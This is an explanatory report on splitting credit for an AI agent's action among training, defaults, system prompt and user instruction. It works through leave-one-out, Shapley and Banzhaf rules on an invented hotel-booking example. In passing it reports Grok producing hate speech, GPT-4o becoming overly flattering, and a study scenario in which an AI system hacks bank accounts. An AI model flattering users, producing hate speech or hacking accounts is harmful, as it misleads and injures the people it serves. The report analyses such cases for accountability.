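# Dividing credit for an AI agent's action among training, defaults, system prompts and user instructions

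## The layers behind an agent's action and the question of credit

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. What it does depends on choices that several people made at different times. A company trained the model. Somebody set the defaults, which determine how the product behaves without instructions. A business that offers the agent to its customers wrote the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and a customer typed a request. Dividing credit means assigning a number to how much each choice contributed to the agent's action. Credit here includes blame, since the arithmetic is the same whether or not people like the action.

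Most of the methods come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group can divide what its members produce together. Lloyd Shapley proposed the field's best-known division rule in the early 1950s, and machine-learning researchers now use it widely to explain what models do. No published study appears to have divided credit for one action among all four of training, defaults, system prompt and user instruction, so the evidence has to come from studies of some of these layers.

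### Four layers and who sets them

A layer is an influence that shaped the agent's action and could have been different. The four layers are training, defaults, the system prompt and the user's instructions, and three parties set them. The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator is the business that deploys it, and the user is the person who gives it a task.

| Layer | What it is | Who sets it |
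|---|---|---|
| Training | The process that gives the model its abilities and habits, including the habit of following instructions | Developer |
| Defaults | What the agent or its product does when nobody has instructed otherwise | Usually the developer, sometimes the operator |
| System prompt | Standing text that comes ahead of the user's messages in every conversation | Operator |
| User instruction | What the person asks for, and how | User |

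*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, names the same three parties: Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses different terms that are easy to confuse. It uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, which this report calls an operator.

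The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system-level rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can override one implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to the ranking. The ranking determines which instruction should win when two conflict. It doesn't help divide credit, because instructions often favor the same action.

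OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. The developer may have trained a default into the model, but a default can also be part of the surrounding product, like the order in which a booking tool lists hotels. According to the same post, the *Model Spec* covers only the model, while features such as memory and custom instructions also shape what a user gets.

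These documents record what developers intend. OpenAI gives several reasons why its production models do not fully match the *Model Spec*: training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes produces unintended behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. The text describing a layer therefore cannot show how much that layer contributed to an action. Finding out requires running the agent with and without the layer.

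Few of the parties can see every layer behind an agent's action. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider, the deploying business and the user all add instructions without fully seeing one another's. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and a user typically sees only the chat.

### Why anyone would want a number

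In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, recount the episode and warn that users may attribute such behaviour to the model when a hidden prompt caused it. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the prompt for behaviour that came from the model. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI updated the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly, but a quick fix at one layer is weak evidence that the problem started there. Anyone seeking a lasting fix would still want to know which layer caused the behaviour.

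Developers face a version of this problem within training alone. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how a model's behaviour would have changed if one stage of its training, such as a round of fine-tuning, had never happened. The method does not require retraining the model, and it does not cover prompts. In image classification and toxic text detection, it identified stages that had taught the model spurious correlations.

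On law and regulation, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a risk may come from the interaction of technologies that different firms built, and may appear only once the last firm in the chain puts the system to use. It argues for allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A division of credit could supply only the first of these, contribution.

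When people judge credit case by case, their judgments vary with the details. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user as the most causal when the user had ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored the results of its own safety evaluations. They leaned towards the developer when the user had only told the system to obtain money and the developer had skipped the evaluations. The top-rated party's lead over the next was not statistically significant in either case, and because both parties' conduct differed between the cases, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the user's wording. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a panel of observers would agree on how to divide credit.

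The most explicit demand for a number comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference of two probabilities:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the actual course of events, and τ₋ₚ is the course of events without that party's decisions, with everything else held fixed as far as that makes sense. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor rather than something they observe directly. Their experiments test whether a monitor can spot a failing run early from its partial log, which is easier than measuring κ. Predicting that a run will probably fail does not show how much less likely the failure would have been under a different system prompt. When they divide responsibility for a web-navigation failure among a skill developer,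 a platform operator, an agent developer and a user, they do so by argument, without measuring the effect of removing each party's decisions.

### A game with four players

A cooperative game organises the removals. It consists of a list of players and a number for every group of them. Game theorists call a group a coalition and the rule that gives each coalition its number the value function. In textbooks the players are people or firms that make binding deals, but the calculations for dividing credit do not use those deals. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to agents that jointly bring about an outcome, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that in machine learning a player can be a feature, a token (a fragment of text) or a data point.

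A layer can be a player in the same way. A coalition is then a set of layers that are present while a baseline stands in for each of the others. The coalition's value is the outcome that the analyst measures when exactly those layers are present. The usual notation for this value is v(S), where S is any coalition, but S is also the natural letter for a system prompt, so we write C for the coalition and v(C) for its value.

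The following case is invented, and so is every figure in it. A user asks an agent for a hotel in Lyon, and the agent books one from a partner chain. The outcome is the percentage of repeated runs in which it does so. Four layers are in play:

- T is the post-training that makes the model follow instructions, a later phase of training that comes after the model has learned to predict text.
- D is the developer's preset list order, which puts partner hotels first.
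- S is a line in the operator's system prompt: "prefer partner hotels".
- U is an extra clause in the user's message: "take the first suitable one without asking me".

Every run includes the bare request for a hotel in Lyon, because without it there would be no booking to study. The request is therefore part of the setting rather than a player. Each of the four layers can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, and the analyst needs a value for each.

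| | Neither S nor U | U only | S only | S and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither T nor D** | none: 10 | U: 10 | S: 20 | SU: 20 |
| **D only** | D: 20 | DU: 30 | DS: 30 | DSU: 40 |
| **T only** | T: 10 | TU: 10 | TS: 50 | TSU: 62 |
| **T and D** | TD: 20 | TDU: 30 | TDS: 60 | TDSU: 82 |

With every layer absent the agent still books a partner hotel in 10 percent of runs, simply because some of the suitable hotels in Lyon belong to the chain. With all four present it does so in 82 percent. The layers together add 82 − 10 = 72 percentage points, and those 72 points are what has to be divided. The first 10 belong to nobody. (Textbook games start from zero; subtracting 10 from every cell would turn this one into a textbook game without altering any difference between cells.)

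The marginal contribution of a layer i to a coalition C is v(C with i) − v(C), the change in the outcome when i joins. The operator's line S has eight marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other three layers.

| Already present | Value without S | Value with S | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| U | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D, U | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| T | 10 | 50 | 40 |
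| T, D | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| T, U | 10 | 62 | 52 |
| T, D, U | 30 | 82 | 52 |

S adds 10 points on its own. It adds 40 when T is present, because a model with instruction training acts on the line, while an untrained one mostly carries on as before. If the user has also told the agent not to ask, S adds 52. Training adds nothing without S, but adds 30 or 42 points with it. The difficulty in dividing credit is deciding whether those extra points belong to the operator who wrote the line or to the developer who trained the model to follow it, and the table doesn't settle this.

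The figures are made up, but the dependence they illustrate is plausible. *Prompt Governance?*, a review by Neumann and colleagues of 287 papers on system-level instructions, stresses that a prompt's effect depends on training, the way the model generates text and the context of the conversation. The reviewed papers report conflicting results about what such instructions achieve. Some report fewer unsafe outputs when a prompt spells out the values to follow, while others report that models stay unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions.

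Estimating the table's cells by a shortcut instead of measuring them would hide this. *AgentWorld* (2026), a reliability evaluation for AI agents, also computes Shapley values over 16 coalitions of four players, though its players are evaluation categories, not layers. It calculates each coalition's value by adding the players' separate effects and capping the total at 1. Under that formula, a player with a positive effect can never add more alongside others than it adds alone, so a jump like the one from 10 to 40 could not appear. For the hotel agent, the formula would give the four layers a combined 20 points above the starting 10, because D and S add 10 each on their own and T and U add nothing. It would miss the other 52 points, which can be found only by measuring all 16 cells.

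An operator who can edit the system prompt and test different user messages, but cannot change the model or the list order, can measure only the bottom row of the table of values. In that row, S adds 40 or 52 points, never 10. The operator would learn what its line in the system prompt does in the product as sold, which may be all it needs, but not how much of that effect depends on training.

### What the analyst has to decide

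Even the full table does not determine how to divide the credit, and the table itself depends on earlier choices. Dividing the credit requires five decisions, and a reader of somebody else's percentages should ask about each.

1. The rule. Eight marginal contributions of S have to become one number. The leave-one-out effect takes only the last of them, 52, while Shapley and Banzhaf values average over all eight with different weights.

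2. The outcome. The table counts partner bookings. An analyst who cared about consent might count the runs in which the agent booked without asking, and there the user's clause would presumably matter a good deal more.

3. The list of layers. Training could be one player or several, as it is for Zhang and colleagues. The text on the hotels' own web pages could be a fifth player, which would double the table to 32 cells.

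4. The baselines. "Without S" could mean a system prompt with the line deleted, or one with some neutral line in its place. "Without T" is harder still, since a model with no instruction training may fail to complete a booking at all.

5. The number of runs. Each cell is a percentage over repeated runs of an agent that does not always act alike. With 20 runs to a cell, a single extra booking moves the value by 5 points, half of everything S adds on its own.

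## Three rules for dividing the outcome

In the invented hotel example, each of the three rules turns a layer's eight marginal contributions into a single number. In the formulas below, N is the set of all n layers (n = 4 for the hotel agent), i is the layer whose number we want, and C is any coalition without i.

### The leave-one-out effect

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The analyst replaces one layer at a time with its baseline, keeps the others, runs the agent again and subtracts the new outcome from the original. This takes only five of the 16 cells: the full one and the four with a single layer at its baseline.

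- Training (T): 82 − 40 = 42
- Default list order (D): 82 − 62 = 20
- Operator's line (S): 82 − 30 = 52
- User's clause (U): 82 − 60 = 22

The leave-one-out rule is the ordinary counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have happened without a given layer. Hu and colleagues define a contribution κ that is also a leave-one-out effect, but it removes a party's decisions instead of a layer.

Each number correctly measures the effect of removing one factor. An operator who deleted the line would see partner bookings fall from 82 to 30 percent. But the four numbers sum to 136, even though there are only 72 points to divide, because some points are counted more than once. For example, 30 points need both the training and the line, so removing either one eliminates them, and they are counted in both T's 42 and S's 52.

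### The Shapley value

Suppose the analyst starts with no layers and adds them one at a time, noting how much each changes the outcome. In the order T, D, S, U, the layers add 0, 10, 40 and 22 points. In the order S, U, D, T, they add 10, 0, 20 and 42. Both sets sum to 72 because the outcome is 10 with no layers and 82 with all four. Four layers can go in 4! = 24 orders, and a layer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all 24. These orders are only for calculation and don't have to match the order in which people made their choices.

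Many orders produce the same comparison, so the formula groups them by coalition:

φ(i) = Σ over all C of [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here |C| is the number of layers in C. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the layers in C come before i. With four layers it is 1/4 when C is empty, 1/12 for each coalition of one or two layers, and 1/4 when C contains the other three. For the operator's line:

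φ(S) = 10/4 + (10 + 10 + 40)/12 + (10 + 40 + 52)/12 + 52/4 = 2.5 + 5 + 8.5 + 13 = 29

The same calculation gives 19 for training, 15 for the list order and 9 for the user's clause. The four values sum to 72, so the shares are 26.4 percent for T, 20.8 percent for D, 40.3 percent for S and 12.5 percent for U.

Shapley described the rule in a RAND Corporation memorandum in 1951 and published it in 1953. He wanted to know what taking part in a game was worth to each player.

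### The Banzhaf value

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over all C of [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a layer's marginal contributions over all combinations of the other layers. The line adds 10 points in four of the eight combinations, 40 in two and 52 in two, so its Banzhaf value is 224/8 = 28. Training gets 18, the list order 15 and the user's clause 8. The total is 69, which leaves 3 of the 72 points unassigned.

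The rule comes from the study of voting. According to *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, Lionel Penrose first defined the measure in 1946. It took John Banzhaf's name after his 1965 article on weighted voting in the *Rutgers Law Review*. Machine-learning researchers now use it too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it in 2024 to trace a language model's statement to parts of the text it was given, according to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

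All three rules are weighted sums of the same marginal contributions. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set out the general weights side by side. For four layers they are:

| Other layers already present | Number of such coalitions | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
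| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The results for the hotel agent are:

| Layer | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (T) | 42 | 19 | 18 |
| List order (D) | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Operator's line (S) | 52 | 29 | 28 |
| User's clause (U) | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Sum | 136 | 72 | 69 |

The choice of rule affects the ranking as well as the size of the numbers. The user's clause gets slightly more credit than the list order under leave-one-out, but much less under the other two rules. The clause adds 22 points when everything else is present but nothing on its own, while the list order adds at least 10 points in every coalition.

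### Interaction terms

The differences between the rules come from effects that need several layers at once. An interaction term is the part of the outcome that appears only when a particular set of layers is present together. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. To find it for a coalition, subtract the starting value from the coalition's value, then subtract the terms of every smaller set inside the coalition:

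m(C) = v(C) − v(none) − Σ m(B), summed over all non-empty B that are smaller than C and contained in it

On their own, the operator's line and the list order each add 10 points, so m(S) = 10 and m(D) = 10. Training and the user's clause each add nothing on their own, so their terms are 0. Training and the operator's line together raise the outcome from 10 to 50. The line adds 10 of those 40 points by itself, so m(TS) = 30. The list order and the user's clause together bring the outcome to 30. Subtracting the starting 10 and the list order's 10 gives m(DU) = 10, because "take the first suitable one" matters more when partner hotels come first. Training, the line and the clause together bring the outcome to 62, so m(TSU) = 62 − 10 − 10 − 30 = 12. All the other terms are 0, and these five sum to 72.

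When a term belongs to r layers, leave-one-out assigns the whole term to each of them. The Shapley value splits the term equally, so each layer gets 1/r of it. The Banzhaf value assigns each layer the term divided by 2ʳ⁻¹.

| Term | Points | Each member under leave-one-out | Under Shapley | Under Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TS | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
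| DU | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| TSU | 12 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Each layer's rows add up to its result in the earlier table. For instance, the line's Shapley value is 10 + 15 + 4 = 29.

Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only when three or more layers interact, because both methods split a two-layer term equally. In the hotel case, the whole discrepancy comes from the single three-way term, where Banzhaf gives each layer 3 points and so assigns only 9 of the 12. The gap can be much larger in other cases, and Banzhaf values can also sum to more than the total. If any two of three layers are enough to produce an action, each layer's Banzhaf value is half the total, so the three values sum to one and a half times the total.

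### Four axioms and whether they suit layers

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule to satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

- Efficiency: the values sum to v(N) − v(none), which is 72 points here.
- Symmetry: two layers that add the same amount to every coalition of the others get the same value.
- Null player: a layer that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Additivity: if the analyst adds two tables of values cell by cell, each layer's value in the combined table is the sum of its values in the two.

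Shapley's own list had three axioms. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives them, his efficiency axiom already covers the null player.

Interaction terms show why only one formula satisfies these conditions. Any table of values is a sum of simple tables, each containing one interaction term. One of these tables contains the 30 points that need both training and the line. The list order and the user's clause have no effect in that table, so they get zero. Training and the line get equal shares because neither has any effect there without the other. All 30 points must be assigned, so training and the line get 15 each. Additivity lets the analyst divide every term this way and add up the results.

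**Efficiency.** This axiom requires the shares of credit to add up to the whole outcome. Anyone who wants to state credit as percentages needs it or some substitute, but other uses don't. Wang and Jia (2022), who study how to value individual pieces of training data in *Data Banzhaf*, report that efficiency is the most disputed of the four axioms in machine learning. The outcome is often not money, so the shares don't have to add up to it, and many applications need only a ranking. Without efficiency, the remaining axioms allow a family of rules called semivalues, which includes leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia favour the Banzhaf value from that family because it resists noise. But a developer and an operator who were arguing over percentages would have to explain why the shares didn't add up to 100%.

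**Symmetry** is the axiom most likely to provoke an objection, because it gives months of training and a four-word instruction 15 points each from their joint term. It splits the 30 points equally because they disappear completely if either is absent, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Objections to the equal split appeal to facts outside the table, such as the cost of training or that the same training also makes the model follow thousands of other instructions. Those might be good reasons for an unequal division, but they concern effort or responsibility, and removing layers cannot measure either.

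An analyst who accepts such reasons can express them as weights. Suppose training gets four times the weight of each other layer. Training then receives 24 of the 30 points it shares with the operator's line, and 8 of the 12 in the three-way term. The final division is T 32, D 15, S 18 and U 7, which still sums to 72. The measurements are the same, but training now leads instead of the operator's line. Equal splitting seems to me the better default, because anyone who wants a different split then has to say why. It is still a choice about fairness, and running the agent more often won't confirm it.

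**Null player.** A layer with no effect gets no credit, which is hard to object to. But the axiom covers only layers that add nothing in any combination. Training, for example, adds nothing by itself but isn't a null player, because it strengthens the operator's line. The axiom also applies only to layers that are null in the analyst's own table. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) cites classifiers for which exact Shapley-based scores rank inputs with no influence on a prediction above the inputs with the most influence. An input's Shapley value can be nonzero only if the value function recorded a change somewhere when the input was added, and the formula can't correct a value function that records the wrong changes.

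**Additivity** is mostly a convenience when dividing credit among layers. An analyst can compute Shapley values separately for bookings in Lyon and bookings in Nice, average them, and get the same answer as from a single table of averages. It is less obvious why fairness would require additivity. One reply is that it can be replaced with the more intuitive condition that a layer's value depends only on its own marginal contributions. Combined with efficiency and symmetry, that condition leads to the same formula. Another worry is that the axioms make demands about games that nobody is studying. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to apply them to the game in question, the smaller games within it that involve only some of the players, and any games formed by adding and subtracting those.

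### Redundant, necessary and opposing layers

Simple cases show more clearly what each rule does. Suppose, in another invented version of the hotel case, that the list contains only partner hotels and the system prompt also forbids booking any others. Either layer alone raises partner bookings from 10 to 100 percent, and adding the other changes nothing. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Now suppose instead that neither layer has any effect alone, but together they raise partner bookings from 10 to 100 percent. Both cases have 90 percentage points to divide, and both extend easily to three layers.

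| Case | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two layers is enough | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Any one of three layers is enough | 0 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Both of two layers are needed | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| All three layers are needed | 90 | 30 | 22.5 |

When layers are redundant, leave-one-out gives each of them zero credit, although they clearly caused the bookings. Rescaling can't help because every share is zero. This matters for AI agents because developers and operators often duplicate each other's safeguards on purpose. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse a request that an operator also forbids. Removing either safeguard alone would not change the outcome, so both would look useless under leave-one-out.

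Necessary layers create the opposite problem. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use this case to explain why a weighting system is needed. If every player is essential, each player's marginal contribution is the whole, and the whole can't be given to all of them.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values handle both cases sensibly, but they give the same numbers in both. A reader who sees 45 and 45 can't tell whether removing one layer would stop the bookings or have no effect. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reporting alongside whatever rule divides the credit.

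A layer can also make the action less likely. In a hypothetical case, training and the list order stay fixed as part of the setting, partner bookings start at 20 percent, and the operator's line alone raises them to 60. The user's clause is replaced with "I'd rather not stay with a chain", which alone lowers bookings to 5 percent. The line and the clause together give 25 percent. The line adds 40 points without the clause and 20 with it, so its Shapley value is 30. The clause takes away 15 points without the line and 35 with it, so its value is −25. The two values sum to 5, the net change from 20 to 25.

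The negative value is reasonable because the user pushed against partner bookings, while the operator pushed harder for them. Dividing by the net change of 5 points gives the operator's line 600 percent of the credit and the user's clause −500 percent. Points are much easier to interpret than percentages when layers have opposite effects. An analyst studying a harmful action can expect negative values, since a working safety instruction will have one.

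A Shapley value of zero is harder to interpret than a negative one. It could belong to a null player, or to a layer that encourages the action in some coalitions and discourages it in others, so that the effects cancel out.

### Different tables, identical Shapley values

The redundant and necessary cases are examples of a general problem, which is that different tables can have the same Shapley values. A table for four layers contains 16 values, and the Shapley rule reduces them to four. The table can therefore vary in 12 independent ways without changing any Shapley value. One of these is harmless because it adds the same amount to every cell. The other 11 change how the layers affect the outcome.

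We can see this by comparing the agent in the hotel table with a hypothetical second agent whose layers never interact. In the second agent, training adds 19 points, the list order 15, the line 29 and the user's clause 9, whatever else is present. Starting from 10 percent, it also reaches 82 percent and has the same Shapley values as the first agent.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
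| Shapley values (T, D, S, U) | 19, 15, 29, 9 | 19, 15, 29, 9 |
| Partner bookings with training only | 10 | 29 |
| Partner bookings with training and the line | 50 | 58 |
| Partner bookings with everything except the line | 30 | 53 |

The operator of the first agent could remove 52 points by deleting the line, but the operator of the second could remove only 29. Training makes the first agent responsive to what the operator wrote, while it pushes the second towards partner hotels regardless, which a regulator would probably consider a more serious fault in the model. The Shapley values do not show this difference.

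Li and colleagues prove that a game's Shapley values do not, in general, determine which ranking of its players is best. They score a ranking by adding the players in that order, recording the outcome after each step and summing the results, so a ranking scores well if the outcome rises early. They show that, with three or more players, the possible rankings fall into at least two groups, and that any game can be changed to move its best ranking into whichever group one picks without changing any player's Shapley value.

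The two hotel agents fit the pattern on a small scale. For the second agent, the best order is the Shapley ranking: line, training, list order, clause. For the first agent, the leave-one-out ranking happens to be better. It adds the user's clause before the list order, which gives 20, 50, 62 and 82 percent instead of 20, 50, 60 and 82. The difference is only 2 points, but Li and colleagues give a more drastic example with four players. Ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible order in each of two games, but the worst possible order when the games are added together cell by cell. They found the example almost immediately by random search, so such cases are probably not rare.

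They blame linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. Their alternative is to drop both linearity and efficiency, and find the fixed contributions that come closest to reproducing the whole table. They tested it on 12 datasets, with the input features of decision-tree models as the players. The new methods tended to produce better rankings than Shapley-type and Banzhaf values, though no method was best on every dataset.

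I don't think this is a reason to abandon Shapley values for dividing credit among layers. A ranking method that drops efficiency no longer divides a total, and ranking features in a tree is a different job from settling a dispute between a developer and an operator. A simpler remedy is to publish all 16 cells, or the five non-zero interaction terms, next to the shares. With only four layers, the analyst has already measured every cell to compute the Shapley values, which isn't an option in studies with hundreds of players.

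### Shapley values against simple counterfactuals

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, have argued for years about whether to divide credit at all. Sempere (2019) argued for dividing it in *Shapley values*. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which produces 15 units of value, or fund two separate projects that produce 10 each. P needs both donations, so each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15. If Alice and Bob each maximise their own counterfactual impact, they will choose P and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so maximising those would lead them to choose the separate projects. In Sempere's example of redundancy, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual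 difference, but Shapley values give each of them half the credit.

The opposing view goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he rejects the idea that each participant in a joint act is responsible for a fraction of the total, and holds that people should look at the difference their own act makes. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) applies the argument to two people who save two lives together. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted regardless of the other. According to the essay, each should count two lives, and it doesn't matter that the counts sum to four.

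Toby Ord, another philosopher, used Sempere's example against him in a reply to the post. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can now create 15 units by completing the project or 10 by funding something else. If she follows a simple Shapley value calculation, she will create 10, which makes the world worse. Ord suggested a hybrid that treats settled decisions as part of the background and uses Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live". Another commenter objected that this was no criticism of Shapley values, because a correct calculation would already treat Bob's payment as fixed.

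David Manheim defended Shapley values in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. He argued that few decisions are really settled, because large donors watch one another and adjust their spending the next year. A donor who counts only its own counterfactual impact will try to get others to pay instead of cooperating with them. Several commenters disagreed, and one offered a numerical counterexample. Three groups can each spend 2 units on a project that has a 50 percent chance of success, and success is worth 8 in total, however many of them succeed. If all three take part, the expected gain is 7 − 6 = 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Because that value is positive, all three go ahead, even though the expected gain would be 2 if only one or two took part. Vasco Grilo, who had corrected an earlier version of the calculation, answered that a positive value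 shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that groups should compare it with their other options.

Another commenter argued that Shapley values are suitable for assigning credit but not for choosing what to do. Manheim conceded that they were the wrong tool and edited his post, but he maintained that "just model counterfactuals better" did not solve the problem of cooperation.

That distinction carries over well to AI agents. An operator deciding whether to keep its line, while the model, the list order and the users stay the same, should look at the leave-one-out effect of 52, because the Shapley value of 29 badly understates the effect of deleting the line. If the developer and the operator want to divide credit for the bookings afterwards, they need a rule whose shares add up to the total, since their claims of 42 and 52 add up to more than the 72 points being divided.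 Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, is cautious about finding a perfect rule. He outlines an impossibility theorem for attributing value, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems, and concludes that people have to decide which imperfections they can accept.

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that one act made no difference. This answer to redundancy doesn't require dividing the outcome. An analyst can apply the same idea to layers by removing several at once. Removing both the list order and the operator's line cuts partner bookings from 82 percent to 10 percent, the same as with no layers. The other two layers therefore add nothing on their own, even though the Shapley values of the two removed layers total only 44 points.

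## Stating the outcome to be divided

Before filling in a table of values, the analyst has to decide which action to count and in what unit. For the hotel agent, changing the unit alone can shift the shares much more than switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values does.

The action has to be described before credit for it can be divided. "Booked a partner hotel" covers many possible bookings. "Booked room 214 at one particular hotel" covers only one, and most of the credit for it might go to the list order that happened to put that hotel first. "Booked a hotel" is so broad that the operator's instruction would hardly matter, because the user asked for a hotel anyway. A sensible description matches what the complaint is about, such as the hotel chain or the lack of consent.

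### Probabilities and cut-offs

A single run gives a yes or a no, and the hotel table records the proportion of yeses over repeated runs. This measure suits any action that either happens or doesn't.

A probability describes what the agent tends to do rather than any individual booking. Suppose two customers send the same message and only one gets a partner hotel. The table and the shares are the same for both. The layers made a partner booking 82 percent likely in each case, and chance determined whether it happened. The 72 points therefore measure how much the layers raised the probability of a partner booking, which doesn't fully explain why one occurred.

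Some questions, such as "does this agent usually book partner hotels?", require a cut-off to turn the probability back into a yes or no, and the division of credit depends heavily on where that cut-off lies. If "usually" means at least half of all runs, the hotel agent passes exactly when training and the operator's line are both present, so each gets 50 percent of the credit and the other two layers get nothing. If it means more than half, the combination of only those two layers fails, because it gives a probability of exactly 50 percent. Training and the line then get 41.7 percent each, and the list order and the user's clause get 8.3 percent each. With a cut-off of three quarters, the agent passes only when all four layers are present, so each gets 25 percent.

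Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same kind of jump in two standard statistical models that predict a probability from several inputs. Two cases with nearly identical inputs, one just above the cut-off and one just below, can have very different Shapley values. A cut-off makes sense when the real outcome has one, as when a bank accepts or rejects a loan application. Otherwise it discards information the analyst already has.

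### Percentage points or log-odds

The odds of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The same change in probability moves the log-odds more near 0 or 100 percent than near 50 percent. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.81.

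The hotel agent's log-odds are −2.20 with no layers and 1.52 with all four, a difference of 3.71 to divide. Converting all 16 cells to log-odds and applying the Shapley formula again gives the second row below. The third row uses the logarithm of the probability instead.

| Unit | Training (T) | List order (D) | Operator's line (S) | User's clause (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 26.4% | 20.8% | 40.3% | 12.5% |
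| Log-odds | 23.1% | 24.6% | 40.4% | 12.0% |
| Log-probability | 19.4% | 28.1% | 43.6% | 8.9% |

Training gets more credit than the default list order when the outcome is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured in log-odds, even though the agent's behavior is the same. The list order often raises low booking rates, from 10 percent to 20 or 30, and a percentage point in that range is a larger change in log-odds than one nearer 50 percent. Training only raises rates that are already 20 percent or higher.

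Whether two layers interact also depends on the unit. The list order and the operator's line each add 10 percentage points alone and 20 together, so they don't interact when the effect is measured in points. In log-odds, each adds 0.81 alone but the two add only 1.35 together, so their interaction is negative. Any claim that two layers "reinforce each other" therefore needs to specify the unit.

Multiplying every cell by the same factor doesn't change the shares. If each partner booking earned the operator 12 euros in commission, a table in euros would give the same shares as the table in points. Only curved conversions, such as logarithms, change the shares. Even then, leave-one-out rankings stay the same if the conversion always rises, as Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Every leave-one-out effect is measured from the same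 full cell, so the layer whose removal leaves the lowest outcome ranks first in any unit. For the hotel agent, the ranking is always the line, training, the clause, then the list order.

Changing how the outcome is stated can change the signs of Shapley values as well as their order. Kumar and Chandran found inputs with a positive value for one outcome and a negative value for another, from the same model. This happened partly because they averaged over the possible values of a missing input, and uncertainty affects an average of probabilities differently from an average of log-odds. Converting the finished cells of a table is safer, since it can't reverse the direction of any single marginal contribution. A layer that never lowers the outcome, like all four in the hotel table, keeps a positive value, but a layer that raises the outcome in some coalitions and lowers it in others might still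 change sign.

Whether to measure a change in percentage points or log-odds depends on the question. Suppose one layer raises the rate of a harmful action from 0.1 to 1 percent of runs, and another raises the rate of a different harmful action from 50 to 51 percent. These changes are 0.9 and 1 percentage points, which add 9,000 and 10,000 harmful actions over a million runs. In log-odds, they are 2.31 and 0.04. Percentage points suit questions about consequences, while log-odds suit questions about how strongly a layer influences the agent. For a dispute over one booking, percentage points seem the better default, partly because readers can check them against a count of runs.

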